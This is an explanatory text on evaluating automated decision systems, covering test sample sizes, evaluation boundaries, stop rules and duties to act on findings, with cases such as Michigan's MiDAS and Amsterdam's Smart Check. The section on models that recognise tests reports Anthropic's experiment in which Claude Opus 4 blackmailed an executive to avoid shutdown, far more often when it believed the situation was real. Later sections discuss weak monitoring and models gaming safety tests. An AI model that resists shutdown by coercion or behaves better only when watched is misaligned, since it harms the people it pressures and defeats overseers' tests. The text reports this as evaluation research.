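| Version | Release 4.2 of the software, with one named version of the language model | An update to either, or a change in settings |
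| Setting | A caseworker has 15 minutes to read each claim before refusing it | Automatic refusals, or less time per claim |
| Use | Recommendations on new claims under the current benefit rules | Fraud detection, or reviews of people who already receive the benefit |
| People | Employees and pensioners who apply online in English | Self-employed people, paper forms and translated claims |

The boundary belongs in the same paragraph as the result, because a minister may read no further.

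The finding doesn't cover a new model version, even if it is better on average, because the new version may misread a type of payslip that the old one handled correctly. To test the new version without starting again, the firm can run both versions on the same 3,000 claims and ask caseworkers to check only those where the recommendations differ. The earlier verdicts still apply to the rest, so if 40 recommendations differ, the caseworkers check 40 claims. This works as long as the developer hasn't seen the claims and adjusted the new version to fit them.

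The software needs a separate test for each new group of claimants. Suppose the legislature opens the benefit to 8,000 self-employed people, who have invoices instead of payslips. The firm has tested none of their claims, so even a perfect result for employees is no evidence of how often the software will wrongly refuse the self-employed. Caseworkers should decide these claims without the software until the firm has tested a sample.

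The system can also move outside the boundary even if the software hasn't changed. If the agency cuts staff and caseworkers have three minutes per claim instead of 15, they will probably accept more of the software's mistakes.

### A municipality's recruitment tool

*Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) describes an outside assessment that examined the setting as well as the software. A municipality was considering an AI recruitment tool and wanted to know how to assess it under the EU AI Act. The assessors read the vendor's documents, watched a demonstration and interviewed two of the vendor's staff. They also spoke to two municipal employees who had applied for jobs elsewhere through the tool, and held ten interviews about how the municipality already hired people. They then drew diagrams showing who makes each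 decision and what information they use.

The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and ranks them. The vendor had tested the scoring models it used most and found no detectable bias by gender or ethnicity. The assessors thought the design made such bias less likely, because each model scored a single translated answer without seeing the rest of the interview. But the vendor sometimes sent interviews to human contractors instead, who read the whole interview and so had more clues about who the candidate was. The vendor's tests did not fully cover the contractors' scores. Recruiters could not see whether a score came from a model or a person, and candidates had heard only that AI would evaluate them. The vendor's result may have been correct for the models, but it did not apply to the whole system.

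The vendor also stressed that recruiters, not the tool, make the decisions. But recruiters could not edit the scores, so departing from the ranking took more work than accepting it. How much this matters depends on where in the hiring process the municipality uses the tool. If the tool only filters applications at the start and the municipality then discards the scores, recruiters still judge the remaining candidates themselves. If it replaces the video interviews and draws up the shortlist, recruiters choose from a list they had no part in making. The vendor's bias test can't distinguish between these uses.

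In interviews three months later, staff said the municipality had added formal checkpoints and better record-keeping to its hiring. Brännström and colleagues do not report whether hiring became fairer, and their diagrams show where bias could enter but not how much there is. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm, which was paid for the assessment, so readers should be somewhat cautious about the paper's praise for the method. The case still gives the benefit agency a good reason to spend a few days with caseworkers before testing any claims.

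### How many tests are enough

Suppose the testing firm draws n claims at random from within the boundary and finds no wrong refusals. If the true rate of wrong refusals is p, and errors are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. Software that wrongly refuses one claim in 100 would pass all 300 tests about one time in 20. Software that passes them all could therefore still wrongly refuse 1,000 of 100,000 claims. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same bound, unless there are very few tests. If the firm finds one wrong refusal in 300 tests, the bound rises to about 1.6%.

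The bound is much weaker for small groups. Suppose 15 of the 300 claims came from people with irregular earnings, who make up 5% of all claimants. With no errors in 15 tests, the bound for this group is about 18%. The software could wrongly refuse 900 of these 5,000 people each year, and the overall rate would still be below 1%.

The firm needs 300 claims from the group to get the group's bound down to 1%. A random sample of all claimants would have to include about 6,000 claims to contain that many, so the firm should sample the group separately. It then has to give those claims less weight when it calculates the overall rate.

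A bound of 0.1%, or 100 wrong refusals a year, requires about 3,000 tests without an error. If each claim takes an hour to judge, one caseworker would need almost two years to judge them all. But the firm only has to check the claims that the software refused, because an approval can't be a wrong refusal. If the software refuses 20% of claims, the firm has 600 to check. It would need a separate sample of approvals to find people who received money they weren't entitled to.

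Requiring a test with no errors can also fail good software. If the agency's limit is 500 wrong refusals in 100,000 claims, or 0.5%, the firm needs 598 tests without an error to lower the bound to the limit. Software with half that error rate would make at least one error in 598 tests 78% of the time. A larger test that allows some errors is fairer. If the firm tests 3,900 claims and allows up to 12 wrong refusals, software at the 0.5% limit passes only about 5% of the time, while software with half that error rate passes about 81% of the time.

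These calculations require a random sample of the cases the system will meet, but nobody has a list of everything people might ask the most capable AI models to do. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone, and adding thousands of easier ones would not have helped.

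### When a model recognises a test

Anyone who relies on a test result also assumes that the system behaves the same way in use. Language models can often recognize when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its model Claude Opus 4 handled email for an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. The model blackmailed him 55% of the time when it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was in a test.

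Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model wrote, so the two sets may have differed in other ways. The model is also old by now. But the problem remains, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

If a model recognised nine in ten tests as tests and behaved as Claude Opus 4 did, testers would see blackmail in about 11% of runs, while the rate in real use would be 55%. A clean result would also be much less informative. Suppose the benefit software's language model recognised 270 of the 300 test claims and treated them differently from real ones. Only the other 30 would be evidence about real use, so the upper bound on wrong refusals would be 9.5%, or 9,500 a year instead of 1,000. The firm can't correct for this, because it doesn't know which claims the model recognised.

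Old dates or suspiciously tidy details in test claims could change a screening model's answers, even though the model probably has no goal of impressing its testers. The firm should therefore compare how often the model refuses test claims with how often it refuses similar live ones. If it refuses 12% of test claims and 20% of live ones, the test is a poor guide to real use. An evaluator with access to the model's internals can also suppress the signals that accompany test recognition and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

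A model may also mistake real use for a test. In Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents, the instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected the models to real systems. A model that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real could do harm there.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic argued in its August report that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. It had called this risk "very low" in its previous report. The August report covered models up to July 15, 2026, including one that Anthropic used only internally.

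Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. METR had agreed to the review before Anthropic promised embedded evaluators more access. Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but kept its conclusions.

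METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It could not rule out that the models were misaligned, and called the report "far from adequate" for ruling this out with confidence. It also doubted that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. The examples in the internal version suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

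METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but its reason was the model's limited capabilities. The finding may therefore not hold for the next model, which will probably be more capable. Strong safeguards, had they been the reason, might have protected against that model too. A reader who learns only that METR agreed could easily apply the finding to models that METR never considered.

Different pieces of evidence can share a weakness. To argue that its models have no severe hidden misalignment, Anthropic draws on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, its knowledge of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. The extra evidence adds little if it all fails for the same reason, just as a second tester adds little if both testers use the same old claims. One such reason could be that models recognize when they are being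 tested, since much of this evidence depends on how they behave while being examined.

More access would help evaluators, but it would not remove their uncertainty. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. It is also hard to tell whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to score well on safety tests. METR later had much greater access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but it still reported that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

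### Allowing "insufficient evidence" as a result

An evaluator that can't tell whether a system is safe should be able to say so. METR (May 2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR criticised the survey's size and wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests, but stated that the report's evidence was inadequate. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone. Without the other evidence, the accurate result would have been "insufficient evidence".

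If an evaluator can only pass or fail a system, a developer may gain by withholding information. Suppose the software company makes $800,000 from a favourable report and thinks there is a 40% chance that its records on claimants with irregular earnings would reveal a serious fault. Everything else the firm has seen looks fine. If the firm must pass or fail the system on the evidence it has, the company makes $480,000 on average if it shares the records and $800,000 if it doesn't. If the firm instead reports "insufficient evidence" when records are missing, and the agency can't launch without a pass, withholding them earns the company nothing.

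The company may still prefer a finding of "insufficient evidence" to a failure, because it sounds like a paperwork problem and is less likely to put off other customers. The evaluator's report should therefore list what was missing, who refused to provide it and the reason they gave.

The agency can withhold information too. A director who fears the result could delay handing over old claims until the launch date, then launch the software on the grounds that nobody has found a fault. To prevent this, the state should require caseworkers to keep deciding claims without the software until the evaluator has enough evidence.

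An evaluator might also report inconclusive results too often to avoid blame. Before testing, it should list the records it needs and the number of claims it will test from each group, so that the agency and the company can object to unreasonable demands. If it receives everything on the list and still can't reach a conclusion, it should have to explain why.

Evidence can be missing even when nobody has withheld it. If only 40 foster parents a year claim under a special rule, the firm will need more than seven years to collect 300 of their claims. The agency can launch the software for everybody else and leave those 40 claims a year to caseworkers.

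## What must follow an adverse finding

Suppose the testing firm gets all the evidence it needs and reports that the benefit software wrongly refuses 2% of claims. If nobody has to act on the report, the agency can file it and launch the software on schedule, and the state will have spent $200,000 on an accurate test without protecting any claimants.

### From finding to repair

The agency needs to write down its threshold before the test, because almost any result can look tolerable afterwards. A developer that promises only to act on "serious" risks, for example, can always conclude that a risk wasn't serious. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that five leading developers had published or updated their safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to decide.

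The evaluator should notify the agency and the software company on the same day, before it writes its full report. A draft federal bill from Anthropic would give evaluators 72 hours to report a catastrophic risk to the Commerce Department. But according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), the 72 hours start when the evaluator completes its assessment. An evaluator that finds the danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could stay silent until the end. Counting from the discovery would be safer, though some early alarms will turn out to be wrong.

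The agency should then have to answer in writing by a fixed date, either by describing what it will change or by giving evidence that the finding is wrong. A repair has to cover the people affected as well as the software. If the software ignores the second page of long payslips, the company may be able to fix it in an afternoon, but the agency still has to reopen the claims it refused because of the fault.

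Next, the evaluator retests the software on claims that the developer hasn't seen. A developer who keeps making small changes and asking for another test will eventually pass by luck. In the 3,900-claim test described earlier, software exactly at the 0.5% limit has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt and a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent attempts. The agency should therefore publish every attempt and require a larger test after a second failure.

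Finally, one named person needs the power to stop the system, because a committee can take weeks to meet. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that in June 2026 OpenAI proposed an evaluator who could not block a deployment, while Anthropic proposed that the government could block or reverse one. A good reason not to give the evaluator this power is that an evaluator who is blamed for every failure, but not for needless delays, will stop too many systems.

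### How often AI developers respond

*Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence that AI companies act on what outside evaluators find. It collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 distinct findings about the most capable models.

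They classed 211 of these as adverse. An adverse finding had to be an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer, and it had to show a problem that the developers' own published safety frameworks treat as a possible safety hazard. The last condition makes the findings harder for a company to dismiss, since it has already agreed that such hazards matter.

Of the 211 findings the researchers tracked, 179 met their preset criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document it publicly and say explicitly that it was responding to the finding. The researchers documented governments making some use of 40 of the 211 findings in policy, but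 only one case involved binding action.

The 86% can include hazards that developers acted on without saying so. A company may fix a fault quietly, to avoid advertising a weakness or helping somebody sue, or it may announce a new safeguard without mentioning the finding that prompted it. If developers quietly fixed 65 of the 154 hazards, they responded to half of the 179. The study also covers only published reports. An evaluator may report a fault privately before release and never publish it once the developer has fixed it, so some of the most successful evaluations may be missing. Developers had less time to respond to findings from the summer of 2026 than to earlier ones.

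The count could be too generous in another way, because a company can document a safeguard that doesn't work. Stephen Casper, the first author, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so he already favoured stronger outside checks. But the definitions are clear, and other researchers could apply them to the same reports. Whatever the true response rate, the public usually can't tell an unannounced repair from no repair.

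### Duties to respond in other industries

The Belfer Center study also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI companies would respond more consistently if evaluators had formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up, like those in the other industries.

These mechanisms vary widely in strength among American regulators. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot order changes. However, if it makes a recommendation to the Secretary of Transportation, the secretary must reply in writing within 90 days and say whether the department will carry it out. The Food and Drug Administration asks companies to answer its warning letters within 15 working days, and can go to court to seize products or halt production. The PCAOB, which inspects company auditors, keeps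 its criticisms of an audit firm's quality controls private for 12 months, then publishes any that the firm has not dealt with.

The transport board's arrangement would be the easiest to copy because it requires no power to stop a model. A law could give AI developers 90 days to answer each adverse finding in public. Some would answer that they disagreed or planned to do nothing, but users and legislators would at least know that. The PCAOB's year of silence is better for faults that attackers could exploit, but it would be too long for the benefit software, which wrongly refuses about 167 people every month at a 2% error rate.

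### Who may publish a finding

A researcher who tests a public AI model through an ordinary account can usually publish without asking anyone. This is the fastest way to warn users. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, counts speed among the advantages of evaluators who have no contract with the developer. But the developer has no chance to correct a misunderstanding before publication, and a mistaken report can do real damage to a small company.

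Evaluators with privileged access usually have to let the developer review their findings before publication. Review catches factual errors and gives the developer time to fix a dangerous fault, but it can also let the developer control what readers learn. Kalkar and colleagues write that the leading AI companies largely control what becomes public and how people interpret the results. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, companies report outside audits inconsistently, and their system cards often give little detail. A developer can correct a passage without the power to delete it. The contract could give the developer 14 days to comment and require the evaluator to publish any comment it rejects.

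In a third arrangement, only the government may publish. This protects secrets best, but the public may be unable to tell whether officials ignored a warning. The group Protect Democracy requested records of the White House's unpublished framework for testing the most capable models, and sued to get them. It received 132 pages in September 2026. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that these pages disclosed only a small part of the policy.

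The security case for holding some findings back is strong. Security researchers commonly tell a software maker about a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed period, often 90 days, so that users can install a fix before attackers learn of the flaw. A report that explains how to make a model help design a pathogen may need to stay secret much longer. If anyone can download the model, no later fix will reach the copies people already have.

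This reasoning rarely justifies withholding a whole report. Suppose the testing firm finds that the benefit software wrongly refuses 2% of claims, and that it approves any claim containing a certain phrase. Publishing the phrase would invite fraud, but the rate of wrong refusals would not help a fraudster. The agency should immediately publish the rate and the groups affected, and withhold the phrase until the company has fixed the fault. Each redaction should have a written reason and an expiry date, and someone outside both the agency and the company should approve it.

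### What would let a government block an AI model

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) proposed letting the government prevent or discourage the release of any model with a significant chance of causing a catastrophe. The company then circulated a draft bill to members of Congress, and Politico published it in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people.

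TechSpot reports that the draft also required the risk to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, who would decide whether to stop the release. No other department or agency could suspend the model.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably makes a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models without first having to persuade a judge. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates reacted angrily to the draft and that by October 20 Anthropic had said it would revise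 it.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, thought the draft was too broad. It would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, which Sacks thought would eventually include many start-ups, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He and the safety advocates could both be right, because he objected to which companies must comply and they objected to how rarely the government could act.

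TechSpot mocked the threshold by observing that a model could apparently cause $999 million of damage and kill 49 people without reaching it. This is not a strong objection by itself, because any fixed limit has cases just below it. But while the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act use the same figures to help define the catastrophic risks they cover, Anthropic's draft would also use them to limit the government's power to intervene.

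The word "imminent" could matter more than either figure. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of contributing to $100 billion of damage over the next two years. The expected damage is $5 billion, but a judge could reasonably decide that the danger isn't imminent. Evaluators will seldom be able to show that a danger is imminent. METR's reviews of Anthropic's models mostly describe how uncertain the evidence is, and a result of "insufficient evidence" would not meet the draft's test. A developer that withheld records might therefore be safer from government action than one that shared them.

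Supporters of a narrow trigger reasonably worry about abuse. A government with a broad power to block models could use it against a company that had criticised the president. Involving a judge makes this harder, but it also means the government has to prove the danger. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, criticises evaluations in general for moving the burden of proof away from AI companies. Congress could move it back by making developers show that the risk is low. But METR's reviews suggest that nobody can yet show this with confidence for very capable models, so a strict version of this requirement might amount to a ban.

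On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive published a broader plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). It is based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and pacing the development of the most capable models. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, explains that a qualified agency could block a model that crossed a capability threshold without matching safety and security measures, even if there was no imminent danger. The agency could stop an internal training run as well as a release. Amodei wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions, and says complying with the rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

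The November trigger would be easier for evaluators to work with, because they can test whether a model can plan a cyberattack and whether its safeguards fail, but they can't predict when somebody will use it for one. The agency would still have to choose the thresholds and decide which safeguards are strong enough, and developers would dispute both. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both houses in January, so Congress may soon consider such ideas. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could veto a bill.

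Neither the draft bill nor the November plan would cover the benefit software, so the duty to act on a finding about it has to come from the agency's own rules, its contracts or the courts.

### When each party blames another

Suppose the benefit software passes its test. A year later the agency cuts its staff, leaving caseworkers three minutes per claim, and wrongful refusals increase. The director says that an independent firm tested the system. The firm replies that the failure lies outside the evaluation boundary, because its finding applied to caseworkers with 15 minutes per claim. The software company says that its product hasn't changed. All three statements are true, and nobody has accepted responsibility for the refusals.

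*From Incidents to Insights* (2025) examined 64 reports that a database of AI incidents had labelled as responses, and found that only five were official statements the developer or deployer had volunteered. In others, journalists or regulators had obtained a comment from the company, which often blamed a third party or the user. A magazine publisher, for instance, said it had licensed some suspect articles from another company, which had assured it that humans wrote them.

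The planner can prevent much of this by accepting responsibility for everything outside the boundary. Before launch, the agency's director should sign a statement that the agency will use the software only within the boundary and will answer for the results of any use outside it. The testing firm remains responsible for the quality of its work inside the boundary, and the software company remains responsible for faults in its product and for what it told the firm.

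### The PIP breast implant cases

In a long dispute over breast implants, courts have considered how far an evaluator's responsibility extends. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled many of its implants with industrial silicone. The implants had been certified by TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company that served as PIP's "notified body", the private assessor that European law required. According to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit* (2015), more than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants before they came off the market in 2010. PIP had closed, so 1,700 women and six distributors sued TÜV.

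TÜV argued that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants. A French court found it liable in 2013 and ordered it to pay millions of euros. An appeal court cleared it in July 2015, so hundreds of women had to return their compensation, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled in a similar case from Germany that a notified body has no general duty to test devices, examine a manufacturer's business records or make unannounced inspections. But a body that sees evidence that a device may not meet the rules must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its duties, the law firm Jones Day (2019) explains. The judgment did not decide whether TÜV was liable, according to *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017). National courts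 had to decide that under their own rules, which Taylor Wessing (2017), another law firm, thought might increase uncertainty. Germany's highest civil court rejected the patient's claim in June 2017.

France's highest court took a stricter view in October 2018. TÜV's subcontractor had said it checked PIP's records of raw materials. Jones Day reports that the court therefore expected TÜV to investigate further, which might have shown that the amount of approved gel PIP bought did not match the number of implants it sold. The court threw out the 2015 ruling and sent the case to a different appeal court, according to Reuters' *Top court rules against German certifier in French breast implant case* (2018).

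A month earlier, the final ruling in the criminal case against PIP's executives had recognised TÜV as a victim of the fraud, according to Medtech Insight's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings* (2018). But an evaluator can be a victim of fraud and still be at fault. *French PIP/TÜV decision*, published by the law firm CMS, concludes from a ruling against TÜV that a manufacturer's fraud is not necessarily a defence if a thorough inspection could have uncovered it.

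Later rulings divided responsibility by date. TÜV Rheinland's *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* (2021) says the court found the company not liable to women who had received their implants before September 2006. Other appeal courts reached very different decisions that year. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) reports that France's highest court ruled on four more appeals in May 2023. By then the implants had been off the market for 13 years, so a right to sue the evaluator is a slow way to protect people.

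These cases suggest that honestly stating the limits of an evaluation can protect an evaluator who has no reason for suspicion, but gives much less protection to one who claims to have checked a record that contained a warning. Suppose the testing firm says it has reviewed the benefit agency's staff records. The software refuses 20,000 claims a year, so a 15-minute caseworker review of each refusal would take 5,000 hours. If the records show only 1,000 hours, the firm should investigate and report the mismatch, even though it tested only the software. The contract should state this duty, particularly if a law gives evaluators immunity from lawsuits.

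### A stop rule for the benefit software

The agency's director should sign the following rule before testing starts. It sets the limit at 500 wrong refusals in 100,000 claims.

| When | Trigger | What must happen |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | More than 12 wrong refusals in 3,900 random claims, or in a separate 3,900 from people with irregular earnings | The agency does not launch |
| Each month after launch | 8 to 10 wrong refusals in a random sample of 200 refusals | The director publishes an explanation and a repair plan within ten working days |
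| Each month after launch | 11 or more wrong refusals in the sample | The agency stops using the software by the end of the next working day |
| Each month after launch | The agency has not handed over the sample within ten working days | The same as for 11 wrong refusals |
| At any time | Three wrong refusals with the same cause | Caseworkers decide that type of claim without the software |
| At any time | The agency wants to use the software outside its evaluation boundary | Caseworkers decide the affected claims until the new use passes a test |

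The audit office draws the monthly sample, and a panel of caseworkers who did not make the original decisions reviews it. At an hour per claim, the review takes about one and a half full-time caseworkers. The audit office publishes the count each month.

At the limit, 500 of the 20,000 refusals a year are wrong, so a sample of 200 contains five wrong refusals on average, and 11 or more only about 1% of the time. If the software wrongly refuses 2% of all claims, the sample reaches 11 about 99% of the time. If it wrongly refuses 1%, the sample reaches 11 in only about 42% of months, so the rule stops the software within three months about 80% of the time. The rule rarely affects good software, because at half the limit the sample reaches eight less than once in 200 months.

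The director must order the stop. If the director doesn't do so in time, the state ombudsman, who investigates complaints about public bodies, can order it. Only the ombudsman can allow a restart, after the software has passed a retest and the agency has reviewed every refusal since the last sample with fewer than eight errors. Reviewing one month's refusals would take 20 caseworkers about two weeks.

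The director shouldn't control the restart, because the agency loses about $830,000 in savings each month without the software. At a 2% error rate, the people the software wrongly refuses in a month lose benefits worth about $500,000 a year, but that loss doesn't appear in the agency's accounts.

The rule also depends on having enough trained caseworkers to decide claims by hand. If the agency dismisses them all to save money, stopping the software will leave thousands of people waiting, and the director will be under pressure to keep it running. Keeping 20 extra caseworkers at $80,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year. The agency should subtract this from the $10 million in savings before it promises the minister a figure.

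## Citizens who cannot choose or leave

The benefit agency's stop rule relies on officials to act for claimants, who can do little to protect themselves. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people whom an organisation serves badly can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. If a bank's app keeps losing payments, customers can move to another bank, and the managers will notice the lost income even if nobody complains.

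A benefit claimant has no such exit. The agency picked the software without asking her, no other agency pays the benefit, and she may not know that software assessed her claim. She could give up claiming, but that saves the agency money. A bank loses income when it drives a customer away, while an agency that drives away an eligible claimant comes in under budget. Claimants therefore can't put pressure on the agency in the way that selective users do in *Trust AI Regulation?*

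Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman noticed that Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though lorries competed with them. The customers who would have complained most loudly switched to lorries, and the state covered the railways' losses. An agency can get a similar result by quietly approving the claims of people who threaten to sue, which satisfies the most forceful critics but leaves the fault in place for everyone else.

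The 2021 version of *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* adds to its earlier distinction between consumers and citizens, arguing that people act as both at once and need more voice in a system as it becomes harder to leave. It raises the questions of whether people can withdraw from a system without risk and whether anyone considers and tests what they propose. People cannot withdraw from the benefit agency's system without risk, so the agency needs to make sure that their proposals are considered and tested.

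### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to find and penalise fraud. Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* reports that one aim was to save the cost of more than 400 workers, about a third of the agency's staff. MiDAS searched up to six years of records for suspicious claims, according to Undark's *Government's Use of Algorithm Serves Up False Fraud Charges* (2020). It then sent a questionnaire to an online account that many people no longer checked, and allowed ten days for a reply. A letter followed, accusing the person of fraud. After a 30-day appeal period, the agency began taking money from wages and tax refunds. In most cases, no human looked at the accusation at any stage.

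Some of the rules were wrong. Kevin Grifka earned $9,407.13 in early 2015 before he lost his job in February. The agency divided this sum by the 13 weeks of the quarter and accused him of earning $723.62 in weeks when he had said he was unemployed. MiDAS also treated the employer's account as correct whenever it conflicted with the worker's. Carmelita Colvin's employer reported that she had quit, and the agency demanded more than $13,000 from her. A judge dismissed the case nearly six years later. By then, a sheriff's office had refused her a job because of the accusation and the debt.

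The fine was 400% of the disputed benefits. Kohl explains in *Automated Stategraft* that someone who had received $10,000 would owe $50,000 plus interest. The fund that held the agency's income from penalties and interest grew from about $3 million to more than $69 million in little over a year. The agency therefore profited from false accusations, at least until the lawsuits.

The accused did try to contest the accusations. Brian Russell, an electrician, learned of the accusation against him when the state took $11,000 from his tax refund. He called the agency repeatedly, and when he finally reached someone, he was told he had missed the deadline to appeal. In one month of 2014 the agency left about 90% of more than 260,000 calls unanswered. The backlog of appeals passed 26,000 in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency’s computer failed* (2016). The state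 auditor found that judges had upheld only 8% of appealed fraud findings. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so this doesn't mean 92% of all accusations were false. But anyone who had counted the judges' decisions would have had good reason to stop the system long before the auditor reported in February 2016.

The agency stopped making fully automatic accusations in September 2015, under pressure from the federal government and a lawsuit. It later reviewed a first batch of 22,000 automatic accusations and found that 93% were wrong. Charette reports that in a fuller review, 85% of the 40,195 accusations MiDAS made alone were wrong, or about 34,000. Of another 22,589 in which a person had some part, 44% were wrong.

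The federal lawsuit was settled in 2017. The agency agreed not to accuse anyone without human review, and later reported repaying $21 million. A separate suit in the state courts sought damages over the false accusations. An appeal court dismissed it in July 2017 because the claimants had sued too late, but Michigan's Supreme Court revived it and ruled in 2022 that they could seek damages under the state constitution. Bridge Michigan reports that the state settled for $20 million that autumn. Divided among all 34,000 people whom MiDAS had falsely accused without human review, that would be less than $600 each.

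Some people got nothing from these victories. Kohl, who has represented some of the accused, writes that the agency still treats a decision as final if the person didn't appeal within 30 days, even if the letter went to an old address. The agency was still taking money from some of these people's wages years after it had apologised. Undark found no admission of responsibility in the available testimony from the agency or the three companies that built the software, and Government Technology reports that officials refused to say how or why MiDAS had made the false accusations.

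A later dispute over pandemic payments shows how hard it can be for an auditor to get data from such an agency. In January 2023 the state auditor criticised the agency for not adequately answering questions about people whose repayments it had waived. The agency's director, Julia Dale, objected that the auditor was penalising it for not supplying data it was still working through. She had not wanted to take experts off their jobs to produce more, according to WKAR's *Report finds UIA ineffective in processing unemployment claims during pandemic* (2023). That December, in its reply to another audit, Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Fraud and Investigation Activities* (2023), the agency said it was slow to make changes because its system was ageing and it depended on its vendor.

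Dale had a point, because the same few experts were also needed to pay people. But an evaluator's legal right to data is of little use if only those experts can extract it. The benefit agency should buy software that lets the audit office export every claim, recommendation and final decision without anyone's help, and should test the export before paying the last instalment.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

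Amsterdam was much more careful. Its Smart Check model was meant to flag welfare applications that needed investigation for fraud or error. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw* published a joint investigation of the model in 2025, after the city let them examine it closely.

The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out nationality, gender and age, and chose a type of model whose scoring people could inspect. The city hired the consulting firm Deloitte and asked other outsiders for advice. One of them, Hans de Zwart, a former head of the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, thought that using such a model on real people had basic flaws that nobody could fix.

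The city also consulted its Participation Council, which includes benefit recipients and their advocates. The council opposed the project, partly because it feared discrimination. It had good reason to worry, since in the previous decade the Dutch tax authority had falsely accused thousands of parents, many from immigrant families, of childcare benefit fraud.

Before the pilot, the city tested the model on past investigations and found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training cases, and the gap largely disappeared in further tests. In 2023 the city piloted the model for about three months on nearly 1,600 real applications, and it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. It was also no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The city abandoned the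 project that November, after spending about €500,000.

With so few applications, some of the new bias may have been due to chance. But the earlier tests also used only people whom the city had already chosen to investigate, while the pilot covered everyone who applied. Even careful tests on the old cases could not show how the model would treat applicants whom investigators had never picked.

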